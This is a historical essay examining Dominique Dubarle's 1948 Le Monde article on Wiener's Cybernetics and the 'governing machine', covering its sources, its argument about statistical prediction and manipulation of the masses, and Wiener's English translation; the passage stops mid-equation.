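# Dominique Dubarle's 1948 article on the governing machine

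## The article, its author and the computers of 1948

On 28 December 1948 the Paris daily *Le Monde* published a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who taught philosophy. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written a technical book about control and communication in animals and machines. The first two thirds of Dubarle's article cover the new calculating machines, and the rest turns to politics. Dubarle imagined a governing machine ("machine à gouverner"), a state apparatus that would collect data on society, forecast its course and make political decisions. He warned at the end that its forecasts would be stable only in a world worse than Hobbes's Leviathan.

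Most readers outside France know Dubarle from the part of the article that Wiener translated in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). The philosopher Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls the article the first exposition of cybernetics, though he must mean the first in France, since he lists American notices from the month before. He also ranks it among the earliest pieces in any general newspaper on the machines that French speakers later called "ordinateurs".

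### Cybernetics, prediction and games

In his introduction, Wiener gave the name cybernetics to "the entire field of control and communication theory", in both machines and animals (reproduced in MIT Libraries' *Year 88*, 2011). He took the word from the Greek for steersman. According to Johnson's *'French' Cybernetics* (2014), he had first thought of *angelos*, messenger, but dropped it because English readers would think of angels. Wiener did not know that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had used *cybernétique* in 1834 for the science of government. Triclot thinks this older sense helped French writers move from engineering to the management of human affairs, and he counts Dubarle as an early case. Dubarle's article gives that idea little support, since he called the book's title mysterious and mentioned neither Ampère nor the steersman.

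Control, in Wiener's sense, works by feedback. A device measures the result of its action, compares it with a goal, and uses the difference to correct what it does next. A household thermostat, the example in Technology and Society, reads the temperature of the room and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Wiener held that the same scheme describes living things, from single cells to human beings. Segal (2009), in *Programmer un pays*, a history of cybernetics in East Germany, names two central ideas in the theory, that the principles of regulation are universal and that the notion of information serves to characterise them. Dubarle took up the second and never mentioned feedback by name. The omission is odd because the difficulty that troubled him most is a feedback loop, in which people react to the results of each move and so change the situation.

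Dubarle took the idea of statistical prediction from Wiener's war work. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had designed a control system for anti-aircraft guns. *Norbert Wiener*, in The New York Review of Books, explains that because a shell takes time to climb, the gunner must aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, and he has only its past track to go on. Dubarle described the problem as finding where the pilot is most likely to be a moment from now, given the type of aircraft, his route so far and the fact that he knows someone is shooting at him.

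Wiener's answer was to treat the track as one sample from a large population of possible tracks and to pick the forecast with the smallest error on average. Let *f*(*t*) be the quantity to forecast and *a* the delay. The predictor adds up past values, each with a weight *K*(*s*) that depends on how long ago it occurred, and the best weights are those that minimise the average of

[*f*(*t* + *a*) − ∫ *K*(*s*) *f*(*t* − *s*) d*s*]²

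where *s* runs from zero back into the past. To find them the mathematician needs only one kind of statistic, the degree to which values a given interval apart vary together. This works if the series is "stationary", which means that its statistical regularities stay the same as time passes. The word stands in the title of the book in which Wiener published the theory in 1949. Monoskop, an online archive, notes that the text had first circulated at MIT in 1942 as a classified report. A pilot under fire swerves, but within limits that his aircraft sets, and those limits do not change from one minute to the next. Dubarle doubted that a society offers any such constancy.

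He also borrowed the word "game" from the mathematician John von Neumann without explaining it. In von Neumann's sense, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the choices of all the players, such as chess, a price war or a negotiation. Each player tries to choose well against others who are doing the same.

### A book from Paris

According to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, Wiener came to France in the spring of 1947 for a congress on harmonic analysis that the mathematician Szolem Mandelbrojt had organised in Nancy. In Paris he met Enrique Freymann, the head of the scientific publishing house Hermann, and over lunch he described his work on control and feedback. Freymann suggested that he write a book. Triclot says that Wiener had always refused to write such a synthesis, but this time he agreed. He wrote it over the summer in Mexico, where he was staying with his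 friend the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and Freymann had the manuscript three months after the lunch. Much of this story comes from Wiener's autobiography, *I Am a Mathematician* (1956).

MIT's press then learned of the arrangement, objected, and tried to recover the rights. The two publishers agreed on joint publication, with Hermann keeping the international rights, and the book came out on 22 October 1948 in Paris, Cambridge and New York. Hermann printed the first edition, in English, and the American publishers reproduced it by offset, according to History of Information's *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics", the First Widely Distributed Book on Electronic Computing*. Johnson writes that neither Wiener nor Freymann had expected it to sell well. But it went through five reprintings in six months and had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949.

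A French reviewer who read English could get the book as soon as an American one, but the first French translation did not appear until 2014. This helps to explain why Dubarle wrote at such length about things that a reviewer might usually leave to the book, because most readers of *Le Monde* could learn about its contents only from his article.

Dubarle was still quick, and his review appeared sixty-seven days after the book. Triclot compares this with notices in *Scientific American* and *Newsweek* in November and one in *Time* on 27 December, the day before Dubarle's. But Wiener himself wrote the *Scientific American* piece, adapting it from the book. That leaves *Newsweek* and *Time* as the only outside notices in Triclot's list before Dubarle's, and the one-day gap between the issue dates of *Time* and Dubarle's review doesn't show who wrote first. Time's *In Man's Image* began its explanation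 with control mechanisms, whereas Dubarle began with computers. Specialists took longer to respond. The notice in *Book Reviews* (1950), from the American Mathematical Society, came more than a year after Dubarle's, and its author still felt he had to explain cybernetics before discussing the book.

### The machines that existed

Dubarle opened by remarking that the public was starting to have some idea of the great mathematical machines that Americans had built over the previous ten years. There were very few of them. The best known was ENIAC, an electronic calculator completed in the United States in 1945. Segal, citing a 1958 article by the East German philosopher Georg Klaus, gives its speed as 250 multiplications a second. At that rate a million multiplications would take a little over an hour, so Dubarle's phrase about "millions" of elementary operations in very short times was somewhat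 exaggerated but not absurd.

Dubarle named no machine, but two of his details point to ENIAC, which the American army had funded to compute firing tables. He wrote that the installation covers more than a hundred square metres and works out a shell's trajectory in thirty seconds, less time than the shell needs to reach its target, while a skilled human calculator would need at least two days. But Dubarle's machine represents numbers in binary, with a pulse for 1 and no pulse for 0, whereas ENIAC counted in decimal. His description combines ENIAC's size and speed with the binary design that Wiener favoured.

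In Britain, a prototype at the University of Manchester had run in June 1948. Triclot, following the historian Philippe Breton, calls it probably the first true computer to work anywhere. It counts as a true computer because it stored its program. ENIAC's operators had set up each new problem by changing cables and switches. A stored-program machine holds its instructions in memory along with its data, so the same hardware can do any computing task for which someone can write instructions. Alan Turing had worked out the logic of such a universal machine before the war. Triclot points out that Dubarle missed this idea. Dubarle came nearest to it when he noted in a parenthesis that a machine might alter its own wiring during a calculation, under the control of its program.

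France had no computer. The national research council, the CNRS, had founded the Institut Blaise Pascal in 1946 with two laboratories, one for mechanical calculation under Louis Couffignal and one for analogue calculation under Joseph Pérès. The physicist Léon Brillouin arranged for both men to tour the American projects. Couffignal came home convinced that the Americans were taking the wrong approach. He wanted a machine organised like an office of human calculators, with several stages of the work going on at once. If the designers planned the order of operations well enough, he argued, they could write intermediate results on a tape and do without a large electronic memory, which nobody yet knew how to build properly. He called this the CNRS's "universal" calculating machine in the title of a 1948 article, which ACONIT lists in its collection of computing documents. It was not universal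 by Turing's standard, because it had no stored program and no conditional branches, which let a machine choose its next step according to a result it has just obtained. The CNRS stopped the project in 1952.

Dubarle seems to have drawn on both traditions. Besides the calculators, he listed machines that would let blind people read print by ear, search the world's libraries for references, predict an aircraft's position, run a postal cheque centre and play chess better than an average player. Triclot traces the reading machine, the predictor and the chess player to Wiener's book, and the library and office machines to an article that Couffignal had published in the magazine *Atomes* in February 1948. Dubarle cited only Wiener, so the link to Couffignal is an inference, though a good one. If it is right, the idea of the governing machine came partly from anti-aircraft predictors and partly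 from office machines like those used in banks. Couffignal's own design could not have governed, however, because it had no conditional branches and so could not choose its next step according to the latest figures, as a governing machine would constantly have to do.

Dubarle judged the new machines probably more important than the conquest of nuclear energy and the atomic bomb. Similar comparisons were already being made before he read Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Segal quotes the Marxist journalist Jacques Bergier, who wrote in *Les Lettres françaises* on 15 April 1948, six months before the book came out, that the automation of industry was a revolution more important than the atomic age. Bergier was describing a Soviet plan, and his tone was not very critical. Dubarle extended the comparison to government.

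### Dubarle

Dominique Dubarle was born in 1907 at Biviers, near Grenoble, and died in 1987. He became a priest in 1931 and took his doctorate in philosophy and theology in 1933. He taught at the Saulchoir, the Dominicans' house of studies, and from 1944 at the Institut Catholique in Paris. According to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, a short notice from a French think tank on the future, he trained in mathematical logic and the epistemology of science, and was dean of philosophy at the Institut Catholique from 1967 to 1973. In 1948, the year he reviewed Wiener's book, he also published a study of the last philosophical work of Jean Cavaillès, a philosopher of mathematics whom the Germans had shot in 1944. Triclot says that Wiener's book alternates between hard formulas and high-flown philosophical prose, and few theologians in Paris could have followed it.

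The preface to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet from a Grenoble group hostile to new technology, calls Dubarle *Le Monde*'s "chroniqueur scientifique" (science columnist), but the group offers no evidence. Triclot introduces him as a theologian with a passion for logic, Johnson as "Père Dominique Dubarle", and Futuribles as a religious scholar and philosopher. None of them connects him with a post at the newspaper. The byline reads "P. Dubarle", where the "P." must stand for "Père" (Father), and gives no position. He may have written for *Le Monde* more than once, but it is safer to describe him as an outside contributor with the right training.

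Dubarle remained interested in cybernetics after the review. He joined the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, the first French society for the subject, and in 1950 published an article in the journal *Esprit* that was a good deal calmer than the one in *Le Monde*. In the early 1960s he sat on the terminology committee of the French operational research society. Although he had warned against politics as a calculated game, he also attended a Paris seminar on the mathematics of political and strategic problems, run by Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, the mathematician who brought game theory to France.

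Dubarle's books deal with the place of science in a Christian and political understanding of the world. Futuribles dates *Humanisme scientifique et raison chrétienne* to 1953, *La Civilisation et l'atome* to 1962 and *Approches d'une théologie de la science* to 1967. Some lists of his works date the first two to 1964. An interview supports 1962 for *La Civilisation et l'atome*. In *la bombe atomique n'est pas la pire menace !* ("the atomic bomb is not the worst threat"), Parinaud introduces Dubarle as the book's author, and Dubarle refers to the new nations that had arisen "between 1945 and 1962", which suggests that they spoke in 1962. For *Humanisme scientifique et raison chrétienne*, 1953 is better supported because Futuribles gives a publisher along with the date. Open Library's *Dominique Dubarle* also lists an English version of that book, *Scientific Humanism and Christian Thought*.

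In the interview, Dubarle told Parinaud that he had gone to some of the meetings, from 1945 on, at which scientists had hoped for a world government with scientific advice at its centre. He had also been in the United States during the reactions that led to the hearing against the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. He said the scientists' great disappointment was to discover that politicians saw them as subordinates. They had become indispensable to power but held none. He now thought it quite impossible for all political powers to merge into one world state, although in 1948 a single world government had been one of the two settings he pictured for his machine, and apparently the simpler one. He still worried about control. He expected that biology and psychology would soon make it possible to act on "individuals or the masses", and he wanted scientists to learn to refuse past a certain point.

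### The text and its copies

*Le Monde* ran the article on page 3, under the heading "Une nouvelle science : la cybernétique" and the title "Vers la machine à gouverner…" ("Towards the governing machine…"). A line beneath asked whether the mechanical manipulation of human reactions would one day create "le meilleur des mondes", the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Then came five short headings:

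- the first great relays of the human brain
- the surpassing of the nervous system
- the processes of probabilistic thought
- a prodigious "game of man"
- towards the statistical happiness of the masses, with a question mark in brackets after "happiness"

The wording of several comes straight from Dubarle's text, but the question mark does not. It is not known whether he or an editor added it, though it fits his meaning.

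The journal *Culture Technique* reprinted the article in 1990 (issue 21, pages 47 to 49), and historians have mostly used that version. The reprint explains why Johnson cites pages 47 to 49 of *Le Monde* itself, although a daily newspaper in 1948 had far fewer pages. Johnson also gives the title as "Vers une machine à gouverner le monde" (towards a machine to govern the world), and Futuribles ends the title with a question mark. Pièces et main d'œuvre put a full transcription online in 2021, with scanning errors such as "cru moins" for "au moins" (at least) and "du Teste" for "du reste" (besides).

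Triclot's quotations, which he takes from the reprint, differ from that transcription in a handful of words. Hobbes's Leviathan is an "agréable" pleasantry in one and an "aimable" pleasantry in the other; players must cooperate "suivant le plan" or "selon le plan", both meaning "according to the plan". The transcription is probably more faithful in its choice of words, because a scanner misreads letters but does not swap synonyms. Triclot also quotes one phrase, about machines that gather and process information, in two different orders within the same essay, which suggests that at least some of the variants are copying errors. One variant affects the meaning. In the transcription, deliberate injustice would be "la seule condition possible", the only possible condition, of a statistical happiness of the masses. Triclot omits "possible", which slightly weakens Dubarle's conclusion.

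## Dubarle's argument, step by step

In the transcription by Pièces et main d'œuvre, Dubarle's article has eleven paragraphs, and the governing machine first appears in the eighth. Before that, he described what the new calculators do, placed them in a wider family of devices and compared their circuits with nerves. He needed this groundwork because he defended the governing machine by pointing to machines that already worked or that engineers thought they could build.

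### From calculators to information machines

Dubarle began with speed. By his figures, the machine calculates a shell's trajectory about two thousand times faster than a skilled person, even if that person's two days of work are only eight hours each. His second example was from physics, where some problems involve partial differential equations. These describe quantities that vary in several ways at once, such as the heat at each point of a metal plate from one second to the next. A trained team could spend years on one system of such equations, which the machine could solve in a few days or less.

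Dubarle compared the move from ordinary calculating tools to these machines with the move from a locksmith's file to an automatic lathe. A file helps the hand, while an automatic lathe does the whole job once someone has set it up. He also called the machines the first great "relais" of the human brain, a word that in its old sense means a fresh team of horses that takes over from a tired one. He did not explain why he ranked the machines above the atomic bomb, but these comparisons suggest it was because they take over part of people's thinking, whereas the bomb adds to the force people command.

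Dubarle saw the calculators as the most fully developed members so far of a larger family of machines. He defined the family as machines that collect data, work methodically on a set problem until they reach a solution, and carry the solution out where necessary. They are machines "à rassembler et à élaborer de l'information" (for gathering and working up information), and their results can be decisions as well as knowledge. Among the other machines on his list, the reading machine for the blind and the library searcher supply knowledge, the anti-aircraft predictor supplies a forecast, and the postal cheque centre and the chess player make decisions. The political part of the article depends on this definition, because a government also collects data and makes decisions.

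Triclot admires the definition, since historians of computing now use nearly the same words to separate computers from earlier calculators, but he complains that Dubarle missed Turing's universal machine. The list mixes digital calculators with analogue devices such as the predictor, which work on continuously varying quantities, and Dubarle praised the calculators mostly for the power of their electronics. Turing was arguing in the same years that the logical structure mattered more than the electronics. Without the idea of a universal machine, Dubarle needed a separate device for each task, and the governing machine would be one more for engineers to build. With it, he would have had to ask whether anybody could write the rules of government as a program. He did reach that difficulty, but only near the end and by a different argument.

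Triclot traces part of the list to Wiener and part to Couffignal, but the library machine, which Triclot assigns to Couffignal, may come from Wiener too. The reading machine certainly matches one in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. According to Wiener, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had the task of designing an apparatus that would let blind people read print by ear. The hard part was keeping the pattern of sound the same whatever the size of the letters, so his device scanned the type at a set of magnifications. The book's last chapter mentions a proposal by the engineer Vannevar Bush for mechanical aids to searching large collections. Wiener thought their use limited, because nobody can classify a book under an unfamiliar heading until a particular person has seen that the heading applies to it. Dubarle passed over this doubt and wrote of automatic bibliography on any question, across all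 the libraries of the world. That leaves the cheque centre and the bank as the clearest borrowings from Couffignal.

### Circuits and nerves

Dubarle then introduced Wiener's book, which he called the birth certificate of a new science. As he understood it, the aim of this science was to find analogies between distant fields and exploit them systematically. His main example was the likeness between an electronic calculator and a nervous system. He described the machine's parts and then translated them, as he put it, into the language of physiology.

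| Part of the calculator | Counterpart in the body |
|---|---|
| Input devices that are either on or off | Nerve endings |
| Circuits that carry pulses | Neurons |
| Relays that combine pulses by fixed rules | Synapses |
| Local control units | Ganglia |
| Memory, overall direction and programming | Central nervous system |

The analogy rests on the fact that a nerve fibre fires fully or not at all, so its signal resembles the 1 and 0 of a binary calculator. Brain anatomists could see the likeness too. Wiener says that the anatomist von Bonin came across a diagram of McCulloch's reading machine and immediately asked whether it showed the fourth layer of the brain's visual cortex.

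Dubarle extended the comparison from anatomy to behaviour. He wrote that the machines have, so to speak, reflexes, nervous disorders, logic and even psychopathology. A blown circuit gives a wrong result, and errors in the control circuits can disorganise a whole section of the machine. A flaw in the program can bring on "une véritable folie", in which the machine races through absurd work until someone puts it right. This order follows Wiener's chapters, which go from computing machines and the nervous system to psychopathology and end with society. But Dubarle never asked what a mad governing machine would do or who would put it right, and the danger in his last paragraphs comes from a machine that works as its builders intended.

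### A machine to govern

Dubarle considered a smaller machine before the governing machine. He wrote that some human processes involving whole populations, such as economic life and changes of opinion, seem to show a certain statistical regularity. He asked whether one could not imagine a machine that collected one type of information, for example on production and the market, and then worked out how the situation was most likely to develop, given the average psychology of the people concerned and the measures the authorities could take at that moment.

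A forecast of this kind is conditional. If a government were considering a cap on the price of bread, the machine would need figures for grain, flour and sales, and some estimate of how bakers and shoppers usually behave when the state fixes a price. It would then forecast the likely result with and without the cap. It would rely on how bakers behave in general, without having to predict what any particular baker will do. Wiener's predictor treats pilots in the same way.

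Dubarle then extended the idea to a state apparatus covering the whole system of political decisions. He considered two settings, a world of many states and a single government of the planet, and thought the single government "apparently much simpler". He did not say why, but the likely reason is that with several states, each would have a machine that had to forecast the others. He went on to describe a sole coordinator and a worldwide city, which fit only the single government. He never argued that the world was heading for a single government, and perhaps, after the scientists' meetings he had attended, he felt no need to.

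Dubarle's tone here is hard to judge. He wrote that nothing prevents us from thinking about such a thing, and that we can dream of a time when the machine would make up for the obvious inadequacy of the present heads and usual apparatus of politics. In the middle of that sentence he added "pour le bien ou pour le mal, qui sait ?" (for good or ill, who knows?). He gave no examples of the inadequacy, but Parisians had lived under four cabinets in 1948 and hardly needed any.

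Triclot thinks this political fiction also has a technical purpose. Readers in 1948 could not yet see what information machines would become, and imagining one that ran a whole society helped them see the potential of the machines that already existed. This explains why the fantasy follows so directly from a description of circuits. It doesn't explain why Dubarle spent the next two paragraphs asking in earnest whether the machine could work, since he didn't need to do that if he only wanted an illustration.

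### Why he thought it possible

Dubarle granted that human affairs, unlike numerical calculations, do not allow exact and certain answers. An observer can only determine probable values, so a machine that deals with people must reason probabilistically instead of using the exact, deterministic methods of existing calculators. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, takes this to mean that probabilistic thinking was going to replace the deterministic kind. He compares the passage with the philosopher Cynthia Fleury's 2014 warning against "probabilism", a new dogma under which probability would be the only basis for decisions, and finds Dubarle less alarmed. Moatti is right about the tone, but Dubarle was speaking only of machines that handle human affairs, and he regarded the change of method as a complication that made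 them harder to build.

To show that governing machines were still possible, Dubarle used two of the machines from his list. He cited the anti-aircraft predictor as evidence that a machine can forecast uncertain behaviour. It is a good example because the pilot knows that he is being shot at and tries to be where the gunners do not expect him. Wiener admitted that if pilots could use their chances as intelligently as a good poker player, gunners would have little hope of hitting them. But a pilot's movements do have a pattern, because a very sudden turn would make him faint and might break up the aircraft, his controls take time to act, and under the strain of combat he is likely to fall back on his training. Dubarle wrote that devices of this kind were already in service. This was true of anti-aircraft predictors, but the one that Wiener and Bigelow designed never saw combat.

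His evidence that a machine can also find the best decision, "at least within certain limits", was the chess-playing machine. It would never miss a mate in three moves, and it would foil any plan that depended on seeing four or five moves ahead. A machine can do this by trying each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on, and choosing the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. With thirty possible moves at each turn, the next four turns can go 810,000 ways and the next five more than 24 million. ENIAC could do a few hundred multiplications a second. Even at one multiplication per line of play, it would need more than half an hour to look four turns ahead and most of a day to look five ahead, so Dubarle had good reason to hope for faster machines.

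The chess player was also the weaker of Dubarle's two examples, since nobody had built one that played a full game at the level he assumed. He relied on a note at the end of *Cybernetics*, where Wiener judged that such a machine might well be "as good a player as the vast majority of the human race" (quoted in MIT Libraries, 2011). Dubarle wrote that the possibility of playing machines was enough to establish the possibility of computing political decisions.

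Dubarle linked chess to politics by adopting, without argument, the claim that the processes a government deals with resemble games in von Neumann's sense. He qualified the claim in the same sentence, saying that politics is a game with incomplete rules, a fairly large number of *meneurs* (leading players who conduct the play) and many kinds of data. In chess, two players follow complete rules and can see the whole position on the board.

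### Ruin or cooperation

If all this worked, the machine would make the state "le meneur le plus avisé" (*avisé* means shrewd or well advised) on each particular plane, and the only supreme coordinator of all the partial decisions. The two advantages reinforce each other. A large grain merchant might know the grain market nearly as well as the state does, but only the state could see how a change in grain prices would affect wages, credit and imports, and adjust them all together.

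Dubarle thought that these "enormous privileges" would allow the state to corner every other player, in any circumstances, and leave him a choice between almost immediate ruin and planned cooperation. He did not describe how this would happen, but a merchant, for example, might hold back his stock to wait for a higher price. The state has already forecast that some merchants will do so, and has ordered enough foreign grain to bring the price down before he can sell. If he understands his position, he sells now on the planned terms. Dubarle stressed that the state would get its way by playing the game, "sans violence étrangère" (without any violence from outside the game). He wrote the whole passage in the conditional, and the privileges would have this effect only "if they were scientifically acquired".

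In *Robot Makes Free*, a 2023 article on Wiener's debt to Leibniz, Nemenyi attributes the state's advantage to information. He sees in Dubarle's machine today's intelligence services, such as the Five Eyes alliance of English-speaking countries, whose secrecy keeps out any serious competitor except other states. Dubarle's state does know more than anyone else, but it also wins because it coordinates, so a well-informed opponent could still lose to it. Dubarle also wrote nothing about codes or secret services. Nemenyi's reading fits the later passage about keeping the masses unaware better than this one.

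Dubarle closed the paragraph by remarking that lovers of the "meilleur des mondes" have plenty to dream about. The phrase is the French title of *Brave New World* (1932), and this is Dubarle's only reference to Huxley in the body of the article. In the novel, a world state grows human beings in bottles for fixed castes, trains them in their sleep to like their place, and gives them a drug called soma when they feel unhappy. Its rulers seldom need violence because they have learned that conditioning works better than force. Dubarle made the comparison just after saying that the governing machine would need no violence. The French phrase, unlike the English title, also recalls Voltaire's *Candide*, in which the tutor Pangloss insists through one disaster after another that he lives in the best of possible worlds. So Dubarle was also making fun of people who expected calculation to put everything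 right.

### What stands in the way

Dubarle wrote that "in spite of all this, perhaps fortunately", the governing machine would not arrive in the very near future. He gave two reasons. First, the machine would have to collect and process a very large volume of information quickly, which posed problems he called very serious. But he had already predicted that faster and cheaper machines would soon be available, so this obstacle would shrink with time. Second, he considered the stability of prediction a problem beyond anything people could seriously think of mastering.

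Dubarle had said earlier that politics is a game with incomplete rules. He now added that the rules change during the game, because play produces new material situations and the players react psychologically to the results at each moment. In the bread example, the cap might lead to queues and then to a black market, which the old figures did not cover. Shoppers who have gone without bread will start hoarding at the first rumour of another cap. Statistics from the first cap will then mislead the machine, because the public's behaviour has changed. Dubarle thought that such changes could be extremely rapid, and he offered as a fairly good example the Gallup poll's failure to foresee President Truman's election that November.

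This difficulty undermines both of his examples. The predictor relies on the fixed limits of an aircraft, and the chess player works because a knight moves the same way throughout a game. Dubarle wrote that the mechanical manipulation of human situations would perhaps turn out to be "radicalement infructueuse" (fruitless at the root), although a few lines earlier he had written that prediction was not impossible in theory. Because he qualified these statements with "perhaps" and "in theory", they do not quite contradict each other, but he never said which he believed more.

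Wiener had raised a related doubt in the introduction to the book Dubarle was reviewing. He warned that good statistics about society need long runs of data under essentially constant conditions, and that such runs hardly exist. For example, little can be learned from a single table that combines figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process (a cheap way of making steel in bulk). In Wiener's examples a discovery changes the conditions, whereas Dubarle argued that playing the game is enough to change them. A governing machine would then spoil its own statistics each time it acted, however much data it had.

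### Two ways to keep a forecast stable

Dubarle wrote that, as far as one could judge, only two conditions could bring about stabilisation "in the mathematical sense of the term". He did not define that sense, but from the context, he seems to have meant that a forecast is stable if it still holds after people have reacted to events and to the forecast itself.

One condition is that the mass of players should be sufficiently unaware of what is going on. Those who understand the game then exploit them. Shoppers who do not connect the shortage with the cap will behave the same way next time, so the old figures will remain usable. Dubarle added that the informed players can produce this ignorance themselves by organising a "dispositif de paralysie de la conscience des masses", an arrangement for paralysing the awareness of the masses. He did not explain how it would work.

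Wiener had described something similar in his last chapter. He wrote that where there are enough fools, knaves can profitably exploit them, because a fool's behaviour is about as predictable as that of a rat in a maze. Opinion samplings and radio ratings help the knaves find out which lies will sell a brand of cigarettes or a candidate. But Wiener thought these "merchants of lies" had not yet perfected their trade, because nobody is entirely a fool and the average person is reasonably intelligent about things that come to his direct attention. Dubarle gave no such reassurance. Wiener treated people's predictability as a source of profit, while Dubarle thought it would make the governing machine possible.

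The other condition is a sufficient willingness to rely on one or a few leaders of the game. In this case people may understand everything, even that the cap has caused the shortage, and still act as the plan expects because they have agreed to leave such matters to someone else. Dubarle specified that these leaders would be "arbitrarily privileged" for the sake of the game's stability, meaning that they need not be wiser or better than the others, as long as the others let them lead.

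This last point fits poorly with the earlier picture of the state as the shrewdest player, which dominated because it calculated better than its opponents. The state can calculate better only if its forecasts are stable, and Dubarle has now said that they are stable only when most people are already unaware or obedient. So better calculation alone could not let the state subdue an alert and unwilling population. Some submission would have to exist beforehand, although a state that began with a little might use its forecasts to get more. Dubarle did not draw this conclusion, which matters for judging how much of the danger comes from the machine and how much from the politics around it.

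Dubarle's hope was guarded. He called the delay only "perhaps" fortunate because politicians were governing so badly without the machine that it might not be. By his own account, others can remove the unpredictability that protects people. To do this they would need no scientific discovery, only a public that cannot see what is happening or no longer wants to decide.

### Worse than Hobbes

Dubarle called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, although he had given no theorem or calculation. He thought it helped explain his century, which he saw as hesitating between endless turbulence in human affairs and the rise of "un prodigieux Léviathan politique". He added that Hobbes's Leviathan was only a pleasant joke by comparison.

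In Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), people without a government live in continual fear of one another. To escape this, each agrees with all the others to hand over the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, provided that they do the same. The sovereign's power is almost unlimited, but it rests on that agreement, and its purpose, which every subject can understand, is to keep the peace and protect their lives. Hobbes also held that subjects may defend themselves against anyone who comes to kill them, and that their duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them. Wiener had mentioned the Leviathan in the opening paragraph of his chapter on society, as a man-state made up of lesser men. Dubarle may have picked up the name there, though as a philosopher he probably knew it already.

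Dubarle did not explain why Hobbes's version was the milder one, but his next sentence contains most of the answer. He wrote that mankind now risks an enormous world city in which "l'injustice primitive délibérée et consciente d'elle-même" would be the only possible condition for a statistical happiness of the masses. "Primitive" here means original. Hobbes defined injustice as breaking a covenant, so there could be none before people had made one. In Dubarle's city injustice comes first, and those who commit it know what they are doing. His city also covers the whole world, which Hobbes left divided among many sovereigns. Dubarle's second condition, in which people willingly defer to a few, comes fairly close to Hobbes's agreement. The first has no parallel there, because people cannot consent to something they don't know is being done to them.

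Dubarle used "statistical happiness" to mean well-being measured over the masses. A simple case shows why he distrusted it. Suppose a hundred people all rate their lives at 5 out of 10. Under a new plan, ninety of them rise to 7 and ten fall to 0. The average rises from 5 to 6.3, so the plan succeeds for a machine designed to raise the average. Dubarle went further than this familiar objection to governing by averages. He claimed that the happiness required the injustice. The reason must lie in the two conditions for stability. If the machine can deliver well-being only while its forecasts hold, and the forecasts hold only while the informed manipulate the unaware or a few people enjoy arbitrary privileges, then the injustice comes before any benefit, and even the ninety who gain have suffered it, though they may not know.

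For the same reason he said that such a world would become worse than hell for "toute âme lucide", every clear-sighted soul. Those who can see how the city works are the ones who suffer. Huxley's novel has characters in this position. Its state sends men who have become too conscious of themselves as individuals to islands, and the outsider who refuses its comforts eventually hangs himself.

### Some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher

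The article ends with a modest suggestion, made in a single sentence, that the teams then creating cybernetics might do well to add to their technicians a few serious anthropologists "et peut-être un philosophe curieux de ces matières" (and perhaps a philosopher interested in these matters). Dubarle was such a philosopher himself, and was presumably aware of it. French scholars of the time usually called the study of other peoples ethnology, so by "anthropologists" he may have meant students of human nature in general.

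Dubarle's request is modest compared with his warning, since he did not call for a law or a ban, or ask the scientists to stop. The request also follows from his own omission. Earlier in the article he listed the specialists who came together to build the new machines, among them logicians, statisticians, engineers and psychopathologists, but no one who studied society. But Wiener had written in his introduction that the group's regular meetings in New York, which began in 1946, included the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop. Dubarle seems to have overlooked this, although the reading machine for the blind appears only a few pages later.

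Wiener reported that the anthropologists Bateson and Mead had urged him to devote much of his energy to the social and economic side of cybernetics because the problems of the age were so pressing. He refused because he did not share their hope that such work could do much for the diseases of society.

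## Wiener's English version and where it departs from the French

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) called Dubarle's article a "very penetrating" review and quoted about the last third of it in a chapter on communication machines. The extract runs from the sentence on the rational conduct of human affairs to the closing request for a philosopher and omits no whole sentence. Wiener didn't name a translator, so the English is presumably his own.

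The extract omits the comparison with the atomic bomb, the definition of machines that gather and process information, and the parallel between circuits and nerves. It also omits Dubarle's explanation of what the anti-aircraft predictor and the chess-playing machine could do, though it still cites both as evidence. Wiener partly filled this gap with his own account of a chess machine that looks two moves ahead.

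Wiener also separated two machines that Dubarle had listed as members of one family, the reading machine for the blind and the chess player. He first described devices that help deaf, blind and paralysed people, and then turned to machines with "very sinister possibilities", in which he included the chess player. He introduced Dubarle's idea of a governing machine as the chess machine "grown up and encased in a suit of armor".

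The English wording quoted below comes from the revised edition of 1954, and that of 1950 may differ in places. Steve Heims, a physicist who wrote a book on Wiener and von Neumann, introduced a 1989 reprint of the revised text. He found it more philosophical and less political than the first edition, and he missed the bluntness of some of the earlier comments. Wiener updated the pages around the extract, since he refers there to the first edition and to developments of the 1950s. But Heims also says that Wiener did not concern himself much with the revision, so Wiener probably did not retranslate the passage from *Le Monde*.

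### A machine that tests policies or one that observes

The most important change is in the second sentence of the extract, where Dubarle describes the smaller machine that collects information on production and the market. In French, the machine's forecast depends on the average psychology of the people concerned and on "des mesures qu'il est possible de prendre à un instant déterminé", literally "the measures it is possible to take at a given moment". Wiener translates the phrase as "the quantities which it is possible to measure in a determined instance".

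The French can bear both senses, since "prendre des mesures" can mean either taking action or taking measurements. Wiener's choice of "measurements" is also natural for a mathematician whose own predictor worked from measured values of a changing quantity. But the rest of the sentence favours policy. Dubarle has already said that the machine collects information, so mentioning measurements would only repeat the point. He is also listing what the future of the situation depends on, and it depends on how people usually behave and what the authorities do, but not in the same way on what somebody measures. The sentence before it is about conducting human affairs, which means more than watching them. Triclot, a French reader, takes the phrase as policy without comment. In his paraphrase, the model includes "les effets de nos politiques" (the effects of our policies) and yields several likely scenarios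 by which we can adjust our action.

A little notation makes the difference plain. Let *x* be the information the machine has collected, *p* the average psychology of the population and *m* a step that the government could take. Dubarle's machine calculates

*y* = *f*(*x*, *p*, *m*)

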